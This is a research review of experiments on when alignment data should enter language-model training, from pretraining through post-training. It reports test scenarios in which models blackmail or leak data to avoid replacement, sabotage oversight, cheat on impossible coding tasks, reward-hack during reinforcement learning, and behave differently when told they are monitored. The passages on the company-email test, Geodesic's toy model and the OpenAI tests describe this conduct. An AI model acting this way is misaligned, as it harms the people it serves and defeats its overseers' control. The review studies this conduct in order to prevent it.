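| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The toxic text made the base model worse but easier to correct. Strong steering made the model trained on 4chan noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the row for strong steering overstates its advantage. But when Li, Chen and colleagues steered it only moderately, it predicted ordinary text about as well as the strongly steered clean model and still scored 8.2 on toxicity, compared with the clean model's 19.8. Steering worked best when about 10 percent of the training text came from 4chan, and larger shares brought less benefit.

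The proposed explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so changing one disturbs the others. With more examples, the model represents toxicity more distinctly. This is supported by the finding that simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the model's internal activations after the model was trained on 4chan data.

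### Knowledge and behaviour

The two results are compatible because they concern different things. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model could answer factual questions after someone had tried to teach it the answers, while Li, Chen and colleagues measured how often a model wrote toxic text after someone had tried to stop it. Li, Chen and colleagues did not test whether their corrections survived further training, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to refuse.

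O'Brien and colleagues propose a distinction between dangerous knowledge and bad behaviour. Knowledge of a laboratory technique is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a model that has not read them is unlikely to guess it. Being abusive, or trying to help with a harmful request, does not require rare information. Removing examples of bad behaviour may therefore leave a model able to produce it but less able to recognise it. On this account, developers should delete dangerous facts but keep some examples of bad behaviour, with labels or context.

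Models can also work out harmful knowledge from harmless text, which makes the division less clear. Li, Tang and colleagues showed this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They treated text saying that a drug causes heart failure as acceptable, because patients need to know about side effects, but treated text explaining which drug to use to cause heart failure as harmful.

They trained small models without any of the harmful text and then taught them to refuse harmful requests. After benign fine-tuning, the models still gave harmful answers to 43 percent of these requests, because they had learned to reverse the acceptable facts. Removing every mention of dangerous effects nearly eliminated the harmful answers, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73 to 54 percent. When safety judgements were inserted in the training text instead, the models gave harmful answers to about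 2 percent of requests, and accuracy was 75 percent. Deleting knowledge therefore works only if the filter also removes the facts from which a model could reconstruct it. O'Brien and colleagues' broad filter may have done this with little loss of general ability because dangerous biology is a small part of what a general model learns.

### The missing comparison with a later start

Filtering from the first token makes sense because the model would otherwise train on dangerous text before the filter started. That reason does not apply to refusals, moral lessons or safety judgements, which developers could add at any point. Yet most studies whose results favour an early start include this data from the beginning and compare the resulting model with one that received it only in post-training or not at all.

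Those comparisons mix timing with quantity. In Li, Tang and colleagues' main experiment, the model was trained on hundreds of millions of safety judgements during pretraining, far more than a post-training dataset could contain. Its advantage might come from training on them early, or from training on so many across such varied text. To separate the two, researchers would have to put the same number of judgements into the last part of pretraining. Korbak and colleagues came closest by introducing feedback later, but this also reduced the amount of feedback. Sam and colleagues have since compared several starting points directly.

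Some supporters of safety in pretraining doubt that it has to begin at the first token. Li, Tang and colleagues found that models trained to make safety judgements only in post-training improved rapidly with size, although a gap remained at 4 billion parameters. They suggest that for larger models, adding judgements only later in pretraining might keep much of the benefit and cost less, but they have not tested this.

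## The view that safety data works best late in pretraining

On this view, a developer can add a small amount of safety data just before post-training and get most of the benefit of including it from the first token, at a fraction of the cost. The developer can try several versions of the data and discard the failures, or add the data to an existing base model. Adding the data late also leaves less training afterward in which the model could forget it.

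The main evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained language models on the same kind of synthetic documents, added throughout training, only in midtraining, or only at the very end.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Much of what people write about AI concerns machines that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off. Tice and colleagues tested whether a language model trained on this material learns to behave the same way when the prompt describes it as an AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and varied only the text about AI.

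One model got ordinary data. For another, a keyword filter removed most text about AI, roughly 9 percent of the pretraining data. Two more got ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which were about 1 percent of the tokens in both stages. These were mock news articles, research papers, film plots and other texts about an AI facing a high-stakes decision. The AI behaves well in the positive documents, often after considering the alternative, and badly in the negative ones.

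The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the worse action. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would carry over to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

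| Base model | Misalignment rate, scenarios covered by documents | Misalignment rate, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Negative documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive documents added | 9% | 6% |

Positive documents helped far more than filtering, and they helped almost as much on scenarios that no document had covered. The model trained on ordinary data had a rate of 45 percent, which could mean that it mostly had no preference, since guessing would give 50 percent. That model also favoured one answer position more than the other models did, as a guessing model often does. The drop to 31 percent after filtering is harder to explain this way, because removing information should push a model towards guessing, and so towards 50 percent.

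The kind of document also mattered. Tice and colleagues tried classic novels rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion, and stories about a virtuous character identified only by a new special token. Both were much less effective than the documents built around the test scenarios, so part of the large gain probably comes from how closely those documents resemble the test.

### The same documents at three points in training

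The model with positive documents throughout received 5 billion synthetic tokens in pretraining and 0.5 billion in midtraining. A second model had ordinary pretraining and received only the 0.5 billion synthetic tokens in midtraining. A third had ordinary pretraining and midtraining, then trained on another billion tokens, half synthetic and half repeated from midtraining. Tice and colleagues did the same with negative documents.

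All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 2 million conversations and preference training on about 270,000 pairs of answers. The table gives misalignment rates on the scenarios that the documents covered.

| When the model saw the documents | Synthetic tokens | Positive, base model | Positive, after post-training | Negative, base model | Negative, after post-training |
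|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

In the base models, later documents changed behaviour more, whether they were good or bad. The model with negative documents throughout was trained on eleven times as many of them as the other two, yet its rate was only 6 points above the ordinary model's, while half a billion tokens at the very end raised the rate by 29 points.

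Post-training changed the ranking. Positive documents gave 13.2 percent when used throughout and 15.2 percent when used in the final stage. The final stage therefore kept about nine tenths of the improvement with about a tenth of the synthetic data, and it lengthened the run by only 0.2 percent. A full run cost around $35,000, so the final stage cost less than $100 at the same price per token. Writing the documents cost more, at about $500 per billion tokens.

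Adding the documents late may also have harmed general ability less than including them throughout. The average score on seven benchmarks was 49 percent for the ordinary model, 47 percent for both models with late documents and 45 percent for the model with documents throughout. A developer who had only these numbers would add the documents in the final stage.

### What the comparison can show about timing

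The small difference between 13.2 and 15.2 percent is weak evidence about timing, because the two models were trained on very different amounts of data. Most of the models reached their final misalignment rate early in midtraining, so adding more documents after some point may have no effect. In that case, most of the extra data in the "throughout" model made little difference, and a comparison per token would overstate the effect of late data.

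Each figure also comes from a single training run. The published margins of error cover only the eight ways of presenting each question, so a gap of 2 points between two runs could easily be chance. When Tice and colleagues repeated the comparison on filtered data, adding the documents in the final stage gave the lower rate, 11.9 percent against 15.6 percent for adding them throughout. But they also tested each model with three other system prompts, such as one describing it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. With all three, adding documents throughout gave the lower rate on both filtered and unfiltered data, though in one case by only a tenth of a point. Adding documents throughout training may well have a small advantage, but it used eleven times as much safety data.

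Comparing midtraining with the final stage is fairer, because both models got the same half-billion synthetic tokens. After post-training, the final-stage model was ahead by 9 points in the pair pretrained on ordinary data and by 8.5 in the pair pretrained on filtered data. A gap that appears in two separately pretrained pairs is less likely to be due to chance.

The learning rate probably doesn't explain the advantage either, because it rose to the same peak at the start of both stages and fell to zero along the same curve. But the documents made up 1 percent of the midtraining text and half of the final billion tokens, so the advantage could come from the higher concentration as easily as from the later timing.

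One comparison in the table favours an early start. The model with documents throughout got the same midtraining mix as the midtraining-only model, plus 5 billion synthetic tokens in pretraining. In the base models, these early documents weakened the effect. After post-training, they lowered the misalignment rate by 11 points if they were positive and by nearly 18 points if they were negative, meaning they described badly behaved AIs. This left the model trained on negative documents throughout with a lower misalignment rate than the model trained on no synthetic documents.

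Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct a bad behaviour more easily if the model already represents it well, which is similar to the explanation Li, Chen and colleagues gave for training on 4chan text. If so, early documents help by teaching the model about the subject, whether they are positive or negative. However, the result comes from one run, and the model's misalignment rate in that run also dropped substantially at the start of midtraining, although the share of negative documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues could not explain the drop.

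The study does not test for a critical period, because it has no model trained on half a billion synthetic tokens early and none afterwards. Its post-training was also a mild test of persistence. It included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples dealt with dangerous requests and toxic language, so they hardly covered the power-seeking and deception in the scenarios.

### Whether order or content makes the effect last

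When Tice and colleagues first posted their results on a forum, they claimed that positive documents in pretraining gave a model "alignment-in-depth". In that version of the study, benign fine-tuning largely reversed the effect of post-training on ordinary models, while models trained on those documents kept their good behaviour. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger asked whether the difference came from the order of the data or from its content.

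Roger proposed a test in which a developer would fine-tune an ordinary pretrained model on the same synthetic documents, in the same number, then put it through post-training and fine-tune it further. He guessed that content mattered more than order, and gave a 50 percent chance that the effect would last about as long as in the original experiment. He also suspected that much of the effect came from the documents' similarity to the test questions.

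The research team replied that they wanted to run such comparisons. They also said that even if order does not matter, a developer may prefer an earlier stage in order to save the last steps of training for capabilities, since those steps are valuable because later fine-tuning often degrades abilities. They added that a good starting point should make later alignment training easier.

The final-stage model in the revised study comes close to the first half of Roger's test. It is an ordinary model that got the documents only after midtraining, and it kept most of its gain through post-training. This suggests that the documents' content matters more than when the model sees them, at least for whether the gain survives this kind of post-training.

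The revised study also weakened the original claim about depth. The first version used about 120 million tokens of benign fine-tuning. The revision used about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and its models generally kept the misalignment rates they had after post-training, whatever their pretraining data. If ordinary models do not revert either, this test cannot show whether early documents prevent reversion.

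Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on subtly bad medical, financial or sports advice. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. All four models showed this effect, and the positive documents did not consistently protect against it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) examines how far the effects of such documents extend.

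### Explaining a behaviour before demonstrating it

Forgetting aside, late documents might matter because post-training usually works by demonstration, and demonstrations can leave open what the model should learn. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model fine-tuned on conversations in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. The model could learn to favour affordable things, American things, or just certain cheeses. All three fit the examples perfectly, so more examples of the same kind will not settle which one it should learn.

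Similarly, what Kleinman and colleagues' matrix-completion networks had learned earlier mattered when the later data allowed several solutions. Li, Wichers and colleagues use this effect by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, a text in which the developer sets out how the model should behave and why. The model then trains on the demonstrations during fine-tuning.

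They tested the idea on two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B. One trained on documents that attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. Both then trained on identical cheese conversations. Afterward, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

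A more realistic test put the model in charge of a company's email. The model came across information that it might be replaced, and it could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The demonstrations were simple conversations with no tools or emails, so the model had to apply what it had learned in a very different setting. The table shows how often it took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
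|---|---|---|
| No added alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The spec documents amounted to only 41 million tokens. The models needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations with them for a comparable result. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, though, Qwen3-32B came close to zero with or without the documents. The documents may therefore reduce the number of demonstrations needed without making the best achievable model safer, although the test was too easy at that point to tell.

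Including reasons in the spec also helped. After training on a spec that contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. The rate of such misuse fell from 20 to 2 percent when the spec included explanations of the values behind each rule, and to 12 percent when it included more detailed rules instead.

These results are less relevant to timing than the word "midtraining" suggests. In the forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a co-author explained that the email tests started from models that had already been through post-training, because the team wanted to know whether the method would help production models. Only experiments like the cheese test followed the intended order. The strongest result therefore shows that spec documents can work even when the model is trained on them after the usual post-training, as long as demonstrations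 follow.

A commenter in the same discussion gave a different argument for putting the documents first. A model that learns the spec before it has any concept of itself can take the spec as a description of what it is, whereas one that already has such a concept might conclude that its developers want it to display certain traits, and play along for now. The author agreed that base models lack this awareness, but pointed out that a capable enough model might later realize some of the documents were synthetic. The email tests cannot show whether a model is playing along, since a model that was would also pass them.

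The method was hard to apply to a larger commercial model. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on demonstrations improved behaviour on all four safety tests. Midtraining on documents helped on most of them and often added to the effect of the demonstrations, but it also often damaged the model's general abilities, and the team spent many weeks without a positive result. They think it helped to start from a pretrained model, since a finished assistant trained on documents could lose its ability to chat or use tools.

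The Gemini models also learned to state the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. A developer who checks after midtraining only whether a model can state its values could conclude too early that the training has worked.

### A constitution in midtraining

Desiree Cho and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on a model with 120 billion parameters, the largest in any of these experiments with published figures. They used the constitution in which Anthropic describes the values it wants its Claude models to have. The hope, according to the University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety*, was that a model would absorb such principles as part of how it builds its understanding of the world.

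Cho and colleagues extracted 40 values from the constitution and generated a corpus of 394 million tokens about them. It contains two versions of the same documents, one with explicit reasoning (about 258 million tokens) and one with the reasoning removed (about 137 million). They mixed one version into midtraining and varied the order of the topics, either mixing them all evenly or moving from the most central values, such as avoiding harm, to the most peripheral. A control model got only ordinary text.

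Cho and colleagues tested the models after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics. In a scenario where the models could resort to blackmail, those trained on the constitution did so less often than the control at each stage, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning made every model more likely to blackmail, but the gap barely changed. The models trained on the constitution also did better at each stage on questions about AI safety, including questions unlike the training documents.

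Other gains disappeared during supervised fine-tuning. Right after midtraining, the constitution models were better at resolving conflicts between values and at holding their position when a user pushed back, and their behavior depended less on whether the prompt said someone was monitoring them. Cho and colleagues suggest that the documents lastingly changed a model's default behavior, and that resisting pressure is harder to teach. The blackmail result doesn't fit this explanation well, since that scenario also puts the model under some pressure.

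The order of topics made no lasting difference, and neither did the written-out reasoning. The result on order fits Roger's guess that content matters more than order, although it only covers order within one short stage. Cho and colleagues did not give another model the same content in post-training, so it might have worked as well there. Their post-training was also small by current standards and included no preference training or reinforcement learning.

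The effect of a much smaller amount of data can fade quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 percent on a 26-question test about animal welfare, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. After 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, the advantage was gone.

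Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents came to about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues used in their final stage, and this smaller amount may explain why the gain did not last. Unlike Tice and colleagues, they also started from a model that had already been through post-training, and they trained only a small set of added weights.

There is also some evidence that the best starting point depends on the fine-tuning that follows. Liu, Neubig and Xiong found in models of up to 1 billion parameters that midtraining data should enter earlier if the later fine-tuning data is less like ordinary pretraining text. They did not test safety data, but conversations with an assistant are quite unlike most web pages, so the finding counts somewhat against leaving all the safety data to the last billion tokens.

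### The model's state before reinforcement learning

Most of these studies stop before long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. Geodesic Research, which produced *Alignment Pretraining*, argues that this stage may be the most important source of misalignment, because it can reward a model for appearing to succeed or for taking actions nobody approved. Later training may not remove these habits, and a more advanced model might even protect them. Geodesic therefore wants to shape the model beforehand, so that it never tries the bad strategies or does not learn from them if it does.

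Geodesic Research's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates why the starting point could matter. A toy model chooses among a few behaviours. Each has a score, $\theta_i$, which determines its probability, $\pi_i$, through the softmax function. Reinforcement learning then changes the scores at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for behaviour $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the model's current average reward. A behaviour gains if it earns more than average, and it gains faster if the model already does it often.

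Suppose the model fails a task 90 percent of the time, solves it to be helpful 6 percent of the time, and solves it only to collect the reward 4 percent of the time. Both kinds of success earn a reward of 1, and failure earns 0. The helpful motive starts out 1.5 times as common as the selfish one, so its score rises faster. By the time the model succeeds on 90 percent of attempts, the equation gives about 73 percent for the helpful motive and 17 percent for the selfish one, a ratio of more than 4 to 1. If the starting shares were swapped, the final shares would be swapped too. The two resulting models would look identical on the training task but might behave very differently elsewhere.

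A good start protects a model much less when cheating earns more reward than honesty. Geodesic also considers a model that can honestly solve 80 percent of tasks but can cheat on all of them, so honesty earns an average reward of 0.8 and cheating earns 1. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns the honest solution, but with enough further training it always switches to cheating. Real training also works from limited samples, so a few lucky early attempts at cheating can lead the model to learn to cheat even from a favourable start.

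Geodesic stresses that the toy model proves nothing about language models. It is now preparing to test the argument by running reinforcement learning on large open models that have had different kinds of midtraining and early fine-tuning. In replications of alignment pretraining, some of the gains have already degraded during reinforcement learning, so a favourable result is far from certain.

The argument also concerns only the model's state when reinforcement learning begins, not how many trillion tokens of training it took to reach that state. Geodesic has stopped doing full pretraining runs. It found that midtraining "can do the job", and starting from existing base models lets it study larger and more capable ones. Leading AI companies also told Geodesic that they could adopt a change to midtraining more easily than one that required training a model from scratch.

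## The view that post-training decides

If a developer can fix a model's behaviour in post-training, the last stage of training, the timing of earlier safety data hardly matters. Post-training is also the cheapest stage to repeat when something goes wrong. Some experiments also support relying on it. In some of these, documents that had changed a model's behaviour made little difference after post-training. In others, post-training improved behaviour widely without any such documents.

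In one experiment, 164 examples at the end of training affected the model more than 190 million tokens of earlier documents. Elasticity, the idea that models drift back towards what they learned from their much larger pretraining data, would predict the opposite.

### Synthetic documents before reasoning training

The positive documents from *Alignment Pretraining* kept much of their effect through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In March 2026, OpenAI tested the same kind of documents in a pipeline closer to a commercial one, with a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini.

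The researchers made three versions of one pretrained model. They trained the first on about 340 million tokens of positive documents, the second on as many tokens of negative documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the documents' effect.

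On multiple-choice questions about fictional AI dilemmas, the positive version did best and the negative version did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study. They were smaller still on questions drawn from a safety textbook, which were less similar to the documents.

The difference mostly disappeared in seven chat tests, which covered behaviors such as deception, blackmail and sabotaging oversight. The positive and negative versions scored about the same on five of them. The positive version did better on blackmail, and the negative version did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. In agentic tests, where a model could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

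Training on either kind of document gave chat results at least as good as training on neither. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI misbehaviour makes the subject more salient to the model, which may then pick up good behaviour more easily during reinforcement learning. But the third version skipped the stage instead of training on neutral text, so the benefit could have come from extra training on articles and stories of any kind.

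Reinforcement learning seems to have mattered more than the documents. Behaviour improved during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail, even though the training problems had nothing to do with safety.

OpenAI calls the results preliminary. It tried only one kind of document, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. The documents may also have made the models better at recognising tests, which would make the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI added the documents just before post-training because changes there are less risky to try, and it acknowledges that the effects of adding them earlier might last better through reinforcement learning. Its results are therefore evidence against adding these documents in midtraining, but not against including safety data from the start of pretraining.

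### Choosing a crew by charter or by cost

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that reveals which of two motives a model follows. The model is a clerk who assigns crews to voyages in an invented sea-trading world. One motive is profit, which means choosing the crew with the lowest total price. The other is obedience to a charter that ignores price and shares work out fairly. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any speciality the voyage needs. The job goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules break ties.

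Baines and colleagues started from base models with 12 to 110 billion parameters. They trained some on synthetic documents about clerks who follow the charter and others on documents about clerks who maximise profit, both mixed with ordinary text. Control models got only ordinary text. After general instruction tuning, they trained every model on 8,192 examples of the task.

In the basic version, both motives led to the same choice in all these examples. In one, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. Kest is the only crew with enough skill, and it is also the cheapest, with total fees of 405 coins compared with 510 for the next cheapest crew. A model that learns to answer "Kest" could be following either motive. The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the charter and profit favoured different crews.

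The table shows how often the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, chose the charter's crew in this test. The midtraining documents came to 190 million tokens.

| Fine-tuning examples | After charter documents | After ordinary text only | After profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% favour profit | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| 2% favour the charter | 92% | 77% | 38% |
| All favour the charter | 98% | 98% | 92% |

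When every example was ambiguous, the documents largely determined the motive. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit over the charter, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 13 percent of the time, down from 90 percent. Increasing the charter documents about fivefold, to a billion tokens, raised this only to 17 percent.

A developer who only talked to the model would probably have missed the change. With or without the 164 profit examples, the model knew the charter's rules about equally well and was about equally likely to recite them when asked how it would choose a crew. It was also about equally likely to say that it preferred following rules to making money. The model with the profit examples had also become sensitive to price, choosing the charter's crew less and less often as that crew became more expensive, while the model with only ambiguous fine-tuning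 kept choosing it.

### How much evidence 164 examples contain

The result is less lopsided than the figure of 2 percent makes it look. Ambiguous examples fit both motives equally well, so they give a model no reason to prefer one. Every example that did distinguish the motives favoured profit. Profit was therefore the only one of the two that fitted all 8,192 examples, and a model that adopts it has not obviously failed. The result is still a practical worry, because real post-training data is also likely to contain a few examples that reward the wrong motive.

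Baines and colleagues also tried a more balanced mixture, in which 10 percent of the examples favoured the charter, 10 percent favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. Most of the earlier documents' effect disappeared, even though neither motive fits all of these examples and one might therefore expect the documents to influence which motive the model learned.

The documents kept more of their effect in a more realistic setting. Baines and colleagues repeated the company-email test from *Model Spec Midtraining*, but replaced some of the good demonstrations with harmful ones. They then measured how often Qwen2.5-32B took a harmful action.

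| Share of harmful demonstrations | With spec documents | Without spec documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

Even with some harmful demonstrations, the model trained on spec documents behaved much better than the model without them. But the harmful demonstrations raised its rate of bad behavior by 25 percentage points, slightly more than the 21-point rise without the documents. The documents gave the model a better starting point but did not make it more resistant to bad examples. When a fifth of the demonstrations were harmful, its rate of bad behavior reached 67 percent, the same as before any of this training.

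The cheese experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues was also less reliable on other models. Baines and colleagues tested whether the documents changed a model's wider preferences more when the cheese conversations followed them. Across six models and two sets of documents, this extra effect was clear in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and not detectable in five.

### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated

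Developers cannot demonstrate good behaviour in every situation a model will meet, so they hope that documents from earlier in training will fill the gaps. Baines and colleagues tested this with fine-tuning examples that all favoured the charter, but only five of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew ever affected the answer. The other two, the weekly limit on voyages and one of the tie-breaks, appeared in the midtraining documents but never mattered in fine-tuning.

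The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without charter documents. The documents helped with the two rules that weren't demonstrated, raising GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19 to 53 percent and Gemma 3 27B's from 26 to 37 percent, but these gains are too small to rely on.

Part of the gain came from worked examples inside the midtraining documents. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples of the two rules with general descriptions, the documents helped less. They saw a similar drop in a 12-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples. Documents with worked examples raised its rate of following the charter from 22 to 65 percent, while documents with only descriptions raised it to 37 percent.

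In another experiment, fine-tuning made models less likely to follow rules that the fine-tuning data did not demonstrate. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, "Python 4", with odd rules such as ending each line with two semicolons. They trained models on documents about the language, then fine-tuned them on programs that used only four of its eight rules. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of those four rose from 76 to 91 percent, while use of the other four fell from 75 to 50 percent. The fall was steeper in smaller models. The programs did not contradict the other four rules, so the fall looks like ordinary forgetting.

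### Reinforcement learning in place of demonstrations

Baines and colleagues also replaced the crew-choice demonstrations with reinforcement learning on ambiguous voyages, where acting on either motive earned the reward. They needed a model that could already reason, so they used a shortcut called grafting. They trained a base version of Gemma 4 on the documents, then added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant.

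With demonstrations, the charter documents made the model follow the charter at least 20 percentage points more often than the control did. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason in writing, the documents helped somewhat before reinforcement learning and slightly less after. The model often used ideas from the charter to narrow its options, and sometimes quoted it word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

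One possible reason comes from Geodesic Research's toy model, in which reinforcement learning favours whichever rewarded behaviour is more common at the start. Before any training on the task, the grafted model chose the cheapest crew in 32 percent of cases and the charter's crew in 26 percent. Reinforcement learning may therefore have amplified an existing lean towards profit, and a model that started with a clear preference for the charter might have kept it.

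The grafted assistant had also completed its original post-training without the documents, so this experiment cannot show how the documents would have affected that training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) found that grafting gives results similar to real midtraining followed by training on 200,000 instruction examples. But it warns that grafting may fail to imitate training that depends on the model already having a behaviour.

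Brazilek and Tidmarsh found the opposite in their work on compassion for animals. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the effect of their documents, while reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not. Both studies are small, and the tasks and rewards differ too much to say which kind of post-training weakens earlier values more.

### Rewarding good behaviour directly

Post-training can also improve behaviour that earlier stages did not target. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), without first training on synthetic documents. They used a language model to write difficult conversations in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation tested one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or caution about irreversible harm,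 and came with criteria for grading the answer.

These conversations replaced 5 percent of an ordinary reinforcement-learning mixture. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on the ordinary mixture. The model trained with the new conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

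The gains also spread between subjects. In another run, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests in other areas. In one of these tests, where the coding tasks were impossible to solve honestly, the model avoided cheating in 40 percent of cases, up from 14 percent.

The reward mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, scores did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. Rewarding the beneficial traits improved scores on seven of them. Some of the improvement may reflect greater caution, since refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions both models had answered.

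The new behaviour was fairly hard to undo. A prompt telling the model to give bad medical advice lowered the comparison model's average score on health tests from 0.40 to 0.14, but the trait-trained model's score only from 0.46 to 0.34. The trait-trained model also resisted harmful fine-tuning better, but here the researchers compared it with a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that any kind of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

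These results are good evidence that late training need not be shallow. They do not show that it matters more than pretraining, because the trait-trained and comparison models had the same pretraining. A model with better earlier data might have shown the traits more strongly at the start, learned them faster or kept them longer.

### Selecting a character or creating one

Early data can still matter a lot when late training succeeds, if late training mostly selects among dispositions the model already has. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training draws out one of them and refines it. This would explain how rewarding good conduct in health conversations could reduce cheating at programming, since good conduct in health conversations and honest programming might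 belong to the same character. Jagadeesh and colleagues similarly suggest that pretraining supplies characters and reinforcement learning entrenches one of them.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for this view. It used checkpoints from early in the pretraining of Olmo 3 to identify directions in the model's internal activations that correspond to character traits. Shifting the finished assistant's activations along these directions still changed how strongly it showed the traits. The model therefore represents such traits early, and post-training does not build a new representation. But post-training could still determine how strongly the model expresses each trait, which is what matters for safety.

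The crew-choice experiment also shows that post-training can do more than select among behaviours a model already has. It can teach a new rule for a narrow task. The control model had never seen the charter before fine-tuning, yet it followed the demonstrated rules 98 percent of the time once all the examples favoured them. It learned the rest of the charter poorly, following the undemonstrated rules only 19 percent of the time.

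A further objection is that the charter was invented, so ordinary pretraining gave it no support, while choosing the cheapest bid is a common idea in pretraining text. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the control model chose the cheapest crew 55 percent of the time and the charter's crew 37 percent. The effect of the profit documents also survived contrary examples better than that of the charter documents. After 164 examples favouring the charter, the model trained on profit documents still chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time, down from 92 percent.

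Honesty and concern for others have far more support in ordinary text than a fictional shipping charter does, so safety data about these values might be harder to override. The company-email results only partly support this. The model with spec documents stayed safer, but a few harmful demonstrations worsened its behaviour about as much as that of the model without them.

### Values spread through pretraining

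Neither OpenAI nor Baines and colleagues added safety data throughout pretraining, so their results don't show whether data added that way would survive post-training better. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, using models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. They inserted short first-person reflections into about a tenth of the documents, each commenting on the preceding text in light of a written constitution. They trained one model on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on the same reflections only in midtraining, then gave both identical post-training.

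In moral dilemmas unlike the training data, the model trained on reflections throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model trained on them late. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) was no better with early reflections than with late ones. The late reflections came during the final cooldown, when the learning rate normally falls, so timing may not explain the whole gap in the dilemmas.

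Still, the early reflections improved results on the dilemmas only when the post-training answers also contained first-person reflections based on the constitution. With ordinary answers to the same questions, the early reflections gave almost no advantage. A developer who shapes a model's values in pretraining could therefore lose the benefit by choosing unsuitable post-training data.

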